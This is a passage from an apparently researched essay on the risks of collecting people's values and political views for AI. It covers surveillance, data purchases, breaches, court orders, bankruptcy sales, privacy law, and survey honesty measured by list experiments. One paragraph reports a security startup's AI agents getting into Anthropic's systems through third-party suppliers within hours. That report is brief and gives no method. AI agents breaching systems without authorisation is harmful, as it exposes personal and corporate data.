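Three labour unions are trying to stop the programme. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by the United Auto Workers with unions of communications workers and teachers, alleges that the government uses automated tools and AI to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for views it dislikes. The unions say these views include hostility to American culture or institutions, "hateful ideology", criticism that officials class as antisemitic, and remarks that make light of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. These are allegations, but many are drawn from officials' own public statements.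 The complaint quotes a July 2025 post in which the presidential adviser Stephen Miller said that officials were working continuously to revoke or deny the visas of foreigners "who espouse hatred for America". The government therefore openly admits to selecting people by viewpoint, at least in this form, but it is unclear how much of the reading is automated.

In March 2026 the government argued that the unions lack standing, meaning the right to bring the case, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. On 1 October Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the suit go ahead, according to EFF (2026), the digital-rights group that helps represent the unions. He has not decided whether the allegations are true. But another federal judge threw out a challenge to the rule that student visa applicants must open their accounts to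 inspection, Inside Higher Ed reports.

### Buying data instead of demanding it

American agencies also buy information about people. A government normally needs a warrant or some other legal order to get someone's phone records, but a company that already has the data can simply sell it. Bowman and Dwyer (2026), in slides from California's privacy regulator, describe agencies that act "as commercial customers rather than legal authorities" and buy access to huge databases through the same kind of contract they use for office software. By then the data may have passed through several firms, and the agency may use it for a purpose unrelated to the reason it was collected.

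Several of these purchases are on record. In March 2026, a group of state attorneys general asked Congress to close what they call the data broker loophole, in a letter published by the New Mexico Department of Justice (2026). The letter cites purchases of billions of airline ticketing records and of phone location data, according to a press release from the Maryland Office of the Attorney General. The Defense Department has acknowledged that it buys commercial data without saying how much, according to Just Security, which also cites a 2020 report that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app. A list of that app's users is close to a list of practising Muslims. Common Dreams describes documents showing that the Department of Homeland Security planned to help ICE by paying Thomson Reuters $125 million for access to databases that include ethnicity,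 social media posts and location.

Little is known about what the agencies then do with the data. In September 2026, Politico (2026) reported that a series of demonstrations in Congress had alarmed both Democrats and Republicans by showing how quickly AI could search commercial databases for Americans who own guns, go to church or do yoga. These aren't political opinions, though a campaign could use the first two to guess how someone votes. The demonstrations showed that such searches are possible with data already on sale, but not that an agency had run them.

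There is some evidence that the Pentagon wanted to use AI models on bulk commercial data about Americans. The Spokesman-Review, drawing on the New York Times, reports that Anthropic had agreed to some intelligence work for the Pentagon but refused to let its models be used on such data. The Pentagon cut ties with the company and dismissed its conditions as "ideological whims", although the two sides have since resumed talks. Senator Ron Wyden then asked Anthropic and three rivals whether they prohibit this use. If the report is accurate, a supplier's terms of service were for a time one of the few obstacles to it, and a different supplier might have allowed it.

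### Intelligence agencies and Chinese profiling tools

Intelligence agencies say they use AI but disclose very little about how. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 wrote that their services used it to summarise material and to help "identify key information in a sea of data". A 2026 investigation by Privacy International drew on leaks, contract notices and public statements, mostly about the United Kingdom. It concluded that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of large amounts of public and private data, and that the tools can likely analyse sentiment and map relationships. These findings are tentative because outsiders can inspect almost none of this work. Privacy International also found that British rules on AI exempt the intelligence agencies from many requirements.

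The Center Square reports that the U.S. intelligence community and the Justice Department have said they do not use AI on databases collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Act permits spying on foreigners, which also picks up some Americans' messages. The agencies have not answered lawmakers' requests for proof, so outsiders can't tell whether the denial is true.

Some evidence about China comes from AI companies, which can see what their users type. In October 2025 OpenAI said that it had banned ChatGPT accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. Another had asked for promotional material for a tool to search X, Facebook and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI could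 not tell whether anyone had built these systems, but the requests show an intention that the Xinjiang platform makes believable. Such evidence is likely to become rarer, because people who build these tools can run a downloadable model on their own computers, where AI companies can't see their requests.

### What AI changes, and what it doesn't

AI makes it cheap to read records of everyone's views. Suppose a ministry holds a million interviews about people's values, each 10,000 words long. An official reading 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes per interview, so reading them all would take about 670,000 hours, or a year's work for 370 people. A language model would process about 13 billion tokens (word fragments), which would cost $13,000 at $1 per million tokens. A better model might cost ten times as much, which is still less than two or three officials' salaries.

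Earlier governments repeatedly collected more data than they could analyse. The Tiger Team had 5,000 names and wrote about 200 reports. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) discusses a much larger example, the US National Security Agency's mass collection of data. When Edward Snowden exposed the programme, the agency struggled to justify it and could point only to a case involving an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball argues that AI removes the protection this limit gave people. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), the historian's testimony to Congress, similarly warns of AI's "drastically increased capacity" to work through the data agencies already have. Both are warnings, and Ball's opening scenario, in which AI personas infiltrate protesters' group chats, is explicitly hypothetical.

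Sceptics argue that data mining doesn't work very well, which is a serious objection to using it to find terrorists but a much weaker one to using it to find a government's opponents. CyberScoop relays the argument that an algorithm needs a great many known examples of a behaviour, "in the millions at least", before it can find a pattern. Terrorists are rare, whereas there may be millions of opponents and plenty of labelled examples. A government that had a dataset of people's own answers wouldn't need to find patterns, because it could read their views directly.

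AI may also reduce the number of people who have to cooperate. The Stasi needed 280,000 staff and informers, any of whom might gossip, stall or defect. With software, a small office could do the reading. Punishment is harder to automate, because somebody still has to dismiss the employee or make the arrest. Venezuela's blacklist worked because many managers were willing to look people up and act on the result.

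Technology does not supply that willingness. Maisanta did its harm with a simple lookup by identity number, and the same records would have done little harm if officials had expected to face consequences for using them. Venezuela's Public Prosecutor's Office opened an inquiry in 2005 and never reported a result, whereas the American professors won a ruling within months, though the appeal could still overturn it. A country can probably hold a good deal of sensitive data without disaster as long as its courts remain independent and its civil service secure.

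### The trouble with notorious cases

These examples are a biased sample, because they all became famous when something went wrong. In many American states anyone can find out which party a voter has registered with, and campaigns use these lists at every election without mass dismissals. Many countries ask about religion in the census, and the murders that followed the Dutch registers are a rare exception. The World Values Survey has asked people about God, democracy and homosexuality for four decades, and there is no well-known case of a government using the survey's files to hunt down respondents.

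The bias also works in the other direction, because some abuses never become public. Hsieh and colleagues could measure the punishment in Venezuela only because the blacklist, Maisanta, had leaked. If it had stayed on ministry computers, 5% lower pay for several million people would have looked like bad luck. The public learned about the Tiger Team's use of Canary Mission because two academic associations sued the government. Secret use of secret lists leaves very little evidence for historians or economists to find, so nobody can say what share of such records governments eventually abuse.

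The share matters less for a global collection than for a national one. Suppose, for illustration, that each country has a 1% chance each year of coming under a government willing to punish people for what they told an interviewer. The chance of this happening in a given country within 30 years is about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). If the collection covers 100 countries and their risks are independent, the chance of it happening in at least one of them within a single year is about 63%. A global collection would also include, from the start, people whose governments already punish dissent. Each of those governments would still need to obtain the records, which might be on a server in another country, held by a company unwilling to hand them over.

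## Who else could obtain the data, and would the law stop them?

A government that wanted records from an unwilling company could steal them, get a court to order their release, or buy them if the company went bankrupt. Criminals, litigants and rival firms can each use at least one of these routes too. People have already used all three routes to obtain data about as sensitive as people's morals and politics.

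### Theft and exposure

On 12 June 2017 Chris Vickery, whose job at the security firm UpGuard was to search for badly secured databases, found a cloud storage folder with no password. Anyone who typed its address could download 1.1 terabytes of files on American voters. UpGuard's *The RNC Files* (2017) traces the folder to Deep Root Analytics, a data firm that worked for the Republican National Committee during the 2016 campaign.

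The files covered 198 million people and included names, birth dates, home addresses and phone numbers. One file scored each person from 0 to 1 on how likely they were to hold certain views, such as wanting lower taxes, an end to illegal immigration or a move away from fossil fuels. Another score estimated whether they had voted for Trump reluctantly. The scores were labelled with code numbers instead of names, but a second file in the same folder linked every code to a name and address.

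UpGuard counts 9.5 billion modelled probabilities, which is 198 million people times 48 columns. Two of those columns contain the person's code and state, so the real number is about 9.1 billion. Some accounts also list abortion and gun control among the subjects, but neither appears in the column headings UpGuard printed for this file. UpGuard's writer found his own scores "astoundingly accurate", though this is one man's impression rather than a test.

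Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deep Root Analytics* reports that the folder was probably open from 1 to 14 June, and that the firm believed only Vickery had accessed it. That may be true, though UpGuard says the period is unknown. American law gave the voters little protection. State data breach laws generally required a company to notify people if it had leaked their names along with something like a Social Security or bank account number, but not if it had leaked their names with a score for their views on immigration.

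Nobody is known to have used the Deep Root files against a voter, but a hacker did use stolen records against patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy centres. In 2018 he copied its database of about 33,000 patients. According to prosecutors, quoted by the Daily Journal, he later demanded about €370,000 in bitcoin from the company. When it refused, he began publishing patients' records in 2020 and wrote to the patients, demanding €200 or €500 from each. More than 24,000 people reported such demands, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*.

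Only about 20 patients paid, so the hacker can hardly have made more than €10,000 from them. The harm he caused was far greater than his profit. Like a therapist's notes, the pharmacist's record would be useful to an extortionist because it contains both a secret and the fact that she is hiding it.

EU law gives health data the same special protection as political opinions, so the hack of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy center, is a fair guide to how much that protection helps after a theft. ImmuniWeb's *Finnish Psychotherapy Center Hacker Gets Nearly 7 Years In Prison* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an appeals court sentenced Aleksanteri Kivimäki, who denies the hack, to six years and eleven months in prison. The Supreme Court has since refused to hear his case. He was free during the appeal because he had already spent so long in custody, and the police are now looking for him.

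The regulator also fined Vastaamo €608,000, but the company was bankrupt by then, and the European Data Protection Board's *Administrative fine imposed on psychotherapy centre Vastaamo for data protection violations* explains that fines are paid last in a bankruptcy. The victims are unlikely to recover much either. Privacy Laws & Business' *Finland* quotes the Finnish Bar Association as saying that only the country's Consumer Advocate may bring a class action, and that no one had used the class action law since it took effect in 2007.

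A rich AI company can afford better security than a chain of clinics, but it also depends on other companies' software. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup only months old, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party programs for sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. *Pesquisadores acessam sistemas da Anthropic em 12 horas* (Batista, 2026) reports that they also reached limited records on customers and employees.

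Anthropic says that the agents never reached customers' conversations with Claude, that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. In the company's account, relayed in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and attacked a supplier's. If so, Anthropic's own software held up well. But anyone who ran worldwide interviews would presumably need suppliers too, such as recruitment panels, translators and transcription services, and some of those would handle the interview data.

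### A small risk, repeated every year

Nobody knows the yearly chance of a breach for a well-run values corpus. If it were 2%, the chance of at least one breach in 30 years would be about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰).

| Yearly chance for each copy | One copy, deleted after 2 years | One copy, kept for 30 years | Five copies, kept for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 14% | 53% |
| 2% | 4% | 45% | 95% |
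| 5% | 10% | 79% | Over 99% |

Deleting the data after two years lowers the risk more than making it four times as secure and keeping it. Sharing it raises the risk, because each outside researcher's copy could also leak. The last column somewhat overstates the chance of a leak, because it is calculated as if the five copies would leak independently. Copies stored with the same cloud provider or handled with the same bad security habits are more likely to leak together, which makes having any leak slightly less likely but makes a leak worse if it happens.

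Thirty years matters more because people can't recover from a leak of their views. People can change a leaked password and banks can replace a stolen card number, which makes the thief's copy useless, but the pharmacist can't replace her view that the abortion law is cruel. Even if she sincerely changed her mind, the file would still contain her old view, and a hostile official would have no reason to believe she had changed it.

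Unlike an opinion about a bus fare, views on religion and abortion often last for decades. In that time, a harsher government may come to hold the record, as happened with the Dutch registers. People may also get no warning that their data has been stolen. The hacker had Vastaamo's records for about two years before the breach became public.

### Court orders

Even perfect security does not protect data from a court order. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they asked for records of ChatGPT conversations as evidence. In November 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. These were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and education customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

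OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but Wang refused. On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order for the whole sample (National Law Review, 2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected the argument that this would invade users' privacy. In March Wang ordered that a further 88 million output logs be handed over, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

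Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) describes the two safeguards Wang relied on. OpenAI would remove identifying details before disclosing the logs, and a protective order would limit what the other side could do with them. Since AI agents can often identify people from what they write, the protective order is probably the more important safeguard. It should work reasonably well against a newspaper's lawyers, who could lose their careers for violating it.

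For part of 2025, the court made OpenAI keep even deleted and temporary chats, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. Stein pointed out that OpenAI's user agreement allowed this. A court could likewise order a collector to keep interviews it had promised to delete after two years.

Someone could plausibly obtain a values corpus through a lawsuit. For example, they might sue a developer because its chatbot seemed to favour one political party, and ask for the records that had shaped its answers. American researchers have partial protection from the Certificate of Confidentiality, a federal document that bars them from revealing participants' identities in court without consent. But it exists mainly for health-related research, and a company's study of how chatbots should discuss immigration might not qualify.

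### Sale and bankruptcy

23andMe, which sold DNA tests to the public, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and a court had to decide who could buy the genetic data of more than 13 million customers. Under American bankruptcy law, if a sale of personal information would break the company's privacy policy, the court must appoint an ombudsman to examine the sale and must weigh the facts before approving it. 23andMe had told customers in its privacy policy that a bankruptcy could lead to a sale, but the court still appointed an ombudsman, whose report ran to more than 200 pages, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025).

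The judge approved a sale for $305 million, a little over $20 per customer. The buyer was TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, had set up a month earlier. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Wins Approval of $305 Million Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025) reports that TTAM outbid the drug company Regeneron and that several states objected to the sale. TTAM agreed to keep customers' rights to delete their data and opt out of research, according to the Utah Attorney General's *23andMe Consumer Advisory*.

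OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025) quotes the judge as saying that the deal "involves a sale of customer data only in a technical sense". That seems fair, and the case shows the procedure working about as well as it can. The founder wanted the company back, there was a competing bid, and attorneys general from across the country were watching. The Missouri Attorney General credited the states' efforts for the privacy terms.

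People who answered questions about their values might get less protection. The Bankruptcy Code's rule covers personal information that people gave a company while obtaining a product or service for personal use. A research volunteer obtains neither, so a bankrupt AI company could argue that the rule doesn't cover its interviews.

In 2023, attackers used passwords stolen from other websites to enter about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe. They copied details of about 6.9 million people through a feature that connects relatives. Someone then advertised a list of users with Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry.

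### Party labels from the post office

Austria's postal service, Österreichische Post, also trades in advertising addresses. From 2017 it used an algorithm to estimate Austrians' political affinities from social and demographic data, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-300/21* (2023). It calculated party affinities for about 2.2 million people without asking them. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems writes in *Legal Analysis* that the aim was to sell the results for election advertising.

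One of the 2.2 million was a lawyer who requested a copy of his data and learned that he supposedly had a high affinity for the populist-right Freedom Party. He found this insulting. He had joined a list of people who refuse advertising mail, so the company had not sold his record, but he sued to stop the processing and asked for €1,000 for the distress.

The company argued that it had a legitimate business interest in making such estimates. In the EU, that is enough to justify many kinds of data processing, but not the processing of political opinions, so the case depended partly on whether a statistical guess counts as a political opinion. Austria's Supreme Court ruled that it does. A calculated affinity attributes a political opinion to a person, and the processing was unlawful because the plaintiff had not given explicit consent, according to CMS's *Landmark ruling of the European Court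 of Justice on compensation* (2023). By this reasoning, the last row of the pharmacist's profile, "centre-left, 71% confidence", has the same legal protection as her own words, even if the guess is wrong.

In May 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person can claim compensation only if someone broke the law and the breach caused the person damage. The damage need not be serious, so distress can count. National courts decide the amount. In December 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the same court ruled that a well-founded fear of misuse can also count as damage. This helps people who can't show that anyone has used their leaked data.

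Österreichische Post settled with a group of roughly 2,000 people, about one in a thousand of the Austrians it had profiled, reportedly for up to €1,350 each. If all 2.2 million had won €1,000 each, the company would have owed €2.2 billion. Schrems, who wants such claims to succeed, wrote before the judgment that awards would not usually exceed a couple of hundred euros. Few people will hire a lawyer for that, so a company could reasonably expect most of its victims never to sue.

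### What European law allows

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. This prohibition would cover nearly everything in a values corpus. The regulation also applies to organisations outside the EU that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour, so it would cover an American company that interviewed its French users, even if the company kept the answers in California.

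A collector would probably rely on one of two exceptions. The first is explicit consent, which people may withdraw at any time. The second, for scientific research, applies only where an EU or national law permits the research and requires safeguards, such as collecting no more data than necessary and replacing names with codes. National laws differ, so a study can be lawful in one member state and need a different legal basis in another.

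Where the research rules apply, a researcher may reuse data that someone collected for another purpose, keep them for longer, and refuse a deletion request if granting it would seriously impair the study. The GDPR's preamble also counts privately funded work as research. These rules are sensible for a cancer registry, but for a values corpus they could weaken the right to deletion, which is one of the few remedies a worried participant has. They would not let the holder pass the records to a campaign.

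In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The draft would define scientific research so that work with a commercial aim can qualify. It would also add an exception for AI developers who find sensitive data in their training sets after trying to keep it out. A developer who deliberately asked people for their political views probably could not use this exception, but might benefit from the definition of research. The European Parliament and the member states must adopt the proposal before it becomes law, and they can amend it first.

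Separate EU rules on political advertising have applied since October 2025. A campaign may use personal data to target online political ads only if the data came from the person concerned and that person separately agreed to this use. The rules forbid profiling based on political opinions, religion or other Article 9 data, even with consent. Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU rather than comply.

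On paper, then, a campaign that bought the pharmacist's record could not use it to target her with an ad on social media. But this targeting rule covers only online advertising. If the campaign used her record to decide whether to send her a letter or knock on her door, which is probably where such a record helps most, only the GDPR would apply.

The EU's AI Act has banned a few practices since February 2025. One ban covers using biometric data, such as a photograph of a face, to infer someone's political opinions or religion. It doesn't cover writing, so the Act doesn't stop a program from guessing a woman's party from her Reddit comments. Another ban covers manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. It probably wouldn't cover an honest argument tailored to someone's values. A third covers scoring people on their behaviour or character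 and then treating them badly in unrelated matters. It could apply to a ministry that used an AI system to rate pharmacists' loyalty and delayed the licences of those with low scores.

### Gaps in American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive people, as it did in the Cambridge Analytica case, but this power is less useful against a company that has made no promises about privacy. About twenty states have passed broad privacy laws. Most of them list religious beliefs as sensitive data but not political opinions. California's list includes "philosophical beliefs", which might cover much of a moral profile. Most of the state laws also exempt nonprofit organisations, including many universities and advocacy groups.

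American law is stricter about what federal agencies may keep. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids them to keep records of how a person exercises the freedoms of speech, religion and assembly, unless a statute or the person permits it. It also makes a broad exception for records that belong to an authorised law enforcement activity. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so foreign students who joined protests could not rely on it.

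Two newer measures are meant to keep Americans' data from hostile states. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has prohibited or restricted bulk transfers to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It covers genetic, biometric, health, financial and location data above certain quantities, even if the sender has removed the names. It also covers some combinations of identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers, when the data includes more than 100,000 people.

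The rule's list does not include political opinions. A file of ten million Americans' names, email addresses and views on abortion could apparently be sent to Beijing without breaking the rule, but the precise locations of 1,000 phones could not. A 2024 law also stops data brokers from selling sensitive data to four of these countries. Its definition of sensitive data includes religion but not politics. It treats a company as a broker only if the company did not collect the data from the people themselves, so an organisation that had conducted its own interviews would not count.

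### Security agencies and laws that conflict

The people who could do the most harm with such records have the widest legal exemptions. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the GDPR does not govern what an intelligence agency does with data it has obtained. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so its bans do not apply to them. A separate data-protection law lets European police process data on political opinions where strictly necessary.

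These exemptions have limits. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a company remains bound by EU law when a government orders it to keep data for national security. The European Convention on Human Rights also applies to spies and police. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated the privacy of John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties, because a police database on extremism still held records of his attendance at demonstrations. Catt had first asked the police to delete the records in 2010.

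A worldwide collection would be subject to many legal systems at once, and some of them conflict. The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, lets US authorities with a valid order obtain data from companies under US jurisdiction, wherever the data are stored. The EU's GDPR recognises a foreign court's order only if it is based on an international agreement. A company that received an American order for a German's interview might therefore have to break one law or the other.

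Russia requires companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data on servers in Russia. China forbids anyone to give data stored there to a foreign court without official approval, and obliges organisations to assist its intelligence services. A collector who followed these rules would put people's private political views within reach of the government most likely to punish them. Storing all the data in one country with strong courts would avoid this, but it would subject everyone's records to that country's laws, including any it might pass later.

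The law would not stop foreign requests either. In the 2000s, researchers working with Boston College interviewed former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and told them that the tapes would stay closed until the interviewees died. In 2011, American prosecutors demanded some of the tapes on behalf of the British authorities, who were investigating a 1972 murder. A US appeals court rejected the interviewers' objections the following year, and the college eventually handed over part of the archive. In 2014, the police arrested the politician Gerry Adams, questioned him for four days and released him without charge. Adams had not given an interview, but other people had talked about him in theirs.

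## Could people refuse to take part, and would they answer honestly?

The former paramilitaries who talked to Boston College's researchers chose to take part, and they presumably spoke freely because they trusted the promise of secrecy. A global dataset of people's values would include many people who were less free to refuse and less confident that their answers would stay secret.

### Pressure to take part

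Compulsion is easiest to recognise when the state asks the questions. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 that officials in Xinjiang were staying in Muslim families' homes, and that the families had to tell them about their lives and political views. Democracies also compel answers, though usually to milder questions. American law requires people to answer the census but forbids forcing them to disclose their religious beliefs.

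Most pressure would probably be less obvious. Suppose the pharmacists' professional body sends its members a link to an AI interview about values, calls it voluntary, and mentions that the licensing ministry supports the project. The pharmacist can decline, but she doesn't know who will see the list of refusals. If nearly all her colleagues take part, her refusal will stand out. The GDPR's preamble treats consent as doubtful when one side has much more power than the other, particularly if a public authority is asking.

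A company can pressure people to take part by withholding something they need. If a chatbot refused to help with job applications until the user completed a values interview, an unemployed person would probably complete it. None of the existing AI collections appears to work this way, but it would be a cheap way to recruit a very large sample.

### Consent to unknown uses

People who ask for consent normally explain how they will use the answers. They can't explain much when collecting a values corpus, because researchers want such data partly for questions nobody has thought of yet. In 2023, nobody could have told PRISM's participants what a model would be able to infer from their conversations three years later.

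Medical researchers often ask for broad consent, which covers a whole category of future studies and leaves a committee to decide which studies belong in it. This works if participants trust the committee and it outlasts changes of owner and government. The alternative is to ask again before each new use. When the PRISM-X team did this, about 35% of the original participants came back. Many of the others had probably lost interest, but each new request would lose more people, and those who stayed might be unusually trusting. The collector would also have to keep the file a thief would most want, the one linking records to people, in order to contact participants again.

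The pharmacist also cannot consent for her brother. Suppose 30% of the country opposes the abortion law, but 60% of opponents' siblings do. If she says she opposes it, the estimated chance that he does too doubles, though nobody has asked him. Her answer also changes the estimates for her neighbours, but by less. It would be absurd to require consent from everyone an answer gives information about, because nobody could then run a survey. A collector can delete what she says about her brother, but only limits on how people use predictions would protect him from the statistical inference.

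### Why fear is enough

People who can't safely refuse to take part can still answer falsely. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for stating a view you don't hold because your real one seems unsafe to state. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his distinction between a private preference, which a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference, which the person conveys to others.

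Fear of punishment can make people answer dishonestly even if the authorities never punish anybody. Suppose a pharmacist thinks there is a 1% chance that her answer will reach a government ministry, and that it would then cost her €40,000. Answering honestly has an expected cost of €400, and she gains almost nothing by telling a chatbot what she really thinks of the abortion law. Her decision depends on the risk she imagines, so even excellent encryption won't make her answer honestly if she doesn't trust it. It is more worrying that people who trust a badly protected project will answer honestly and put themselves in danger.

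Falsification can also hide how common a view is from the people who hold it. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran argued that people hide their dislike of a government while the opposition seems weak, so a small surge in its apparent size can bring down a government that looked stable. For example, ten villagers might all dislike their mayor. The first will say so whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak only once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. At first, only one person speaks. Then the second villager becomes slightly braver and needs only one other person to have spoken. The second now speaks, which is enough for the third, then the fourth, and eventually all ten. A pollster would have recorded a rise in opposition from 10% to 100%, although nobody's opinion of the mayor had changed.

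Some people may have no hidden view to reveal. According to Riddle's *On the Harmfulness of Russian Polls*, people in authoritarian countries have little access to competing interpretations of events, so they may repeat the dominant opinion.

### Counting without confessing

Researchers can estimate how many people hold a sensitive view without asking anyone to admit to it. One technique is the list experiment, which Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin’s popularity real?*, used in Russia. In January 2015 they worked with the Levada Center, a Russian pollster, to survey about 1,600 people:

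1. They randomly divided the respondents into two groups.
2. The first group saw the names of three politicians and said how many of them they supported, but not which. The average was 1.11.
3. The second group saw the same three names plus Vladimir Putin. The average was 1.92.
4. Random groups should support the first three politicians equally, so the difference comes from Putin: 1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, or 81% support.

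When Levada asked Russians directly, 86% said they supported Putin. The gap between that figure and the estimate from indirect questioning was within the margin of error, so the researchers found little evidence that people were lying.

The protection is imperfect because a respondent who supports none of the four has to answer "zero", which reveals that they don't support Putin. The team found little sign that this affected the results much. The list also gives a less precise estimate. Its 95% interval ran from 70 to 91%, compared with 85 to 88% for the direct question, so a list experiment would need dozens of times as many people to match the direct question's precision. Because a list experiment yields only a group estimate, it could show that a values corpus was wrong about a country but couldn't correct any individual's record.

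The same researchers repeated the work between 2020 and 2022, as Russia became more repressive, and published the results in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). The gap had grown to around 20 points, which on its own might suggest that millions of Russians were faking their support. But the researchers had also used the experiment to measure support for people about whom Russians have little reason to lie, including Fidel Castro, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a Communist presidential candidate. Where the table gives a range, the researchers used two different lists.

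| Date | Person | Direct question | List estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 79–81% | 5–7 |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 55–63% | 21–29 |
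| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 23–40% | 14–31 |

Hardly anyone in Russia would fear the police for their opinion of Fidel Castro, so something else must explain most of the gap between his direct and list estimates. The likely cause is artificial deflation, a tendency to count too few items as a list gets longer. Adding Castro's gap to Putin's list estimate roughly corrects for this. It puts Putin's support at 62 to 66% in March 2021, almost exactly what people said when asked directly. For June 2022 it gives 77% with one kind of list and 86% with the other, compared with 84% from the direct question, and each figure could easily be ten points off. Frye and colleagues think it more plausible that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, but they can't rule out that some people gave false answers.

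In early 2021, just after the government jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 20 to 22% of respondents said they supported him, and the lists gave 15 to 23%. If people undercount Navalny on the lists as they do everyone else, his real support was higher than they admitted. Fear may have hidden support for the president's opponent more than it inflated support for the president.

*Solid support or secret dissent?* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) used a list experiment to measure support for the war in Ukraine in an online sample of 3,000 Russians. When asked directly, 71% said they supported the war, compared with an estimated 61% in the list experiment. Deflation could account for this gap, since the gap for Castro was nine points in 2015. But another team found the opposite error in online samples, where a list experiment overstated Putin's popularity, so the true gap might also be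 larger.

List experiments can't reach people who decline to be interviewed. *Why the Discussion of Putin’s Support Has Lost Its Meaning* (Yudin, 2024) describes a common complaint about political polls, that dissatisfied people are afraid to answer honestly and refuse to take part. In June 2022 Levada's cooperation rate was 43%. If 84% of those who took part supported Putin but only half of the rest did, his support among everyone approached would be about 65%. This is an illustration, since nobody knows what the rest thought, and many people in free countries refuse surveys too. *Total Recall?* (2026), a hostile account of Russian polling, cites a Levada survey in which 26% admitted they were afraid to answer political questions, a figure that leaves out everyone who refused to be interviewed.

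Which answers are safe also changes with the government's position. Russia Matters reports that in February 2026 a record 67.2% of Levada's respondents wanted peace talks and 24.3% wanted military action to continue. By then the Russian government was saying it was willing to negotiate, so supporting talks carried little risk.

### Reading less when the state may be watching

People may also censor themselves in private. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney examined whether Wikipedia's readers reacted to Edward Snowden's revelations about the National Security Agency (NSA), which began in June 2013. Penney used monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 English articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the news and another to the months after,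 then measured the jump between them and the change in slope.

Penney excluded the article on Hamas, whose readership soared during two wars in Gaza, and found that views of the remaining articles dropped immediately by just under 25%. Views had been rising by about 41,000 a month, but then began falling by about 26,000 a month.

How much of this was due to fear depends on the comparison. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% at the same time. Views of the 30 most sensitive articles fell by 26%, those of 34 articles about infrastructure by 2%, and those of 23 articles about domestic security by 19%. The additional drop for sensitive subjects was therefore anywhere from 7 to 24 points. (Penney's text calls the 19% drop statistically insignificant, but the accompanying table gives it a P value of 0.010. It lost its significance only after a correction for the way each month's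 traffic resembles the last.)

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the study's care but notes that the data left out mobile readers while people were moving to phones. That could explain part of the long decline, but it poorly explains a sudden drop. An article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016) suggests that news about the NSA may simply have distracted people from terrorism. Other researchers found smaller or shorter effects. Penney cites a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, and a study of Bing searches and use of the privacy browser Tor in which the changes "faded quickly".

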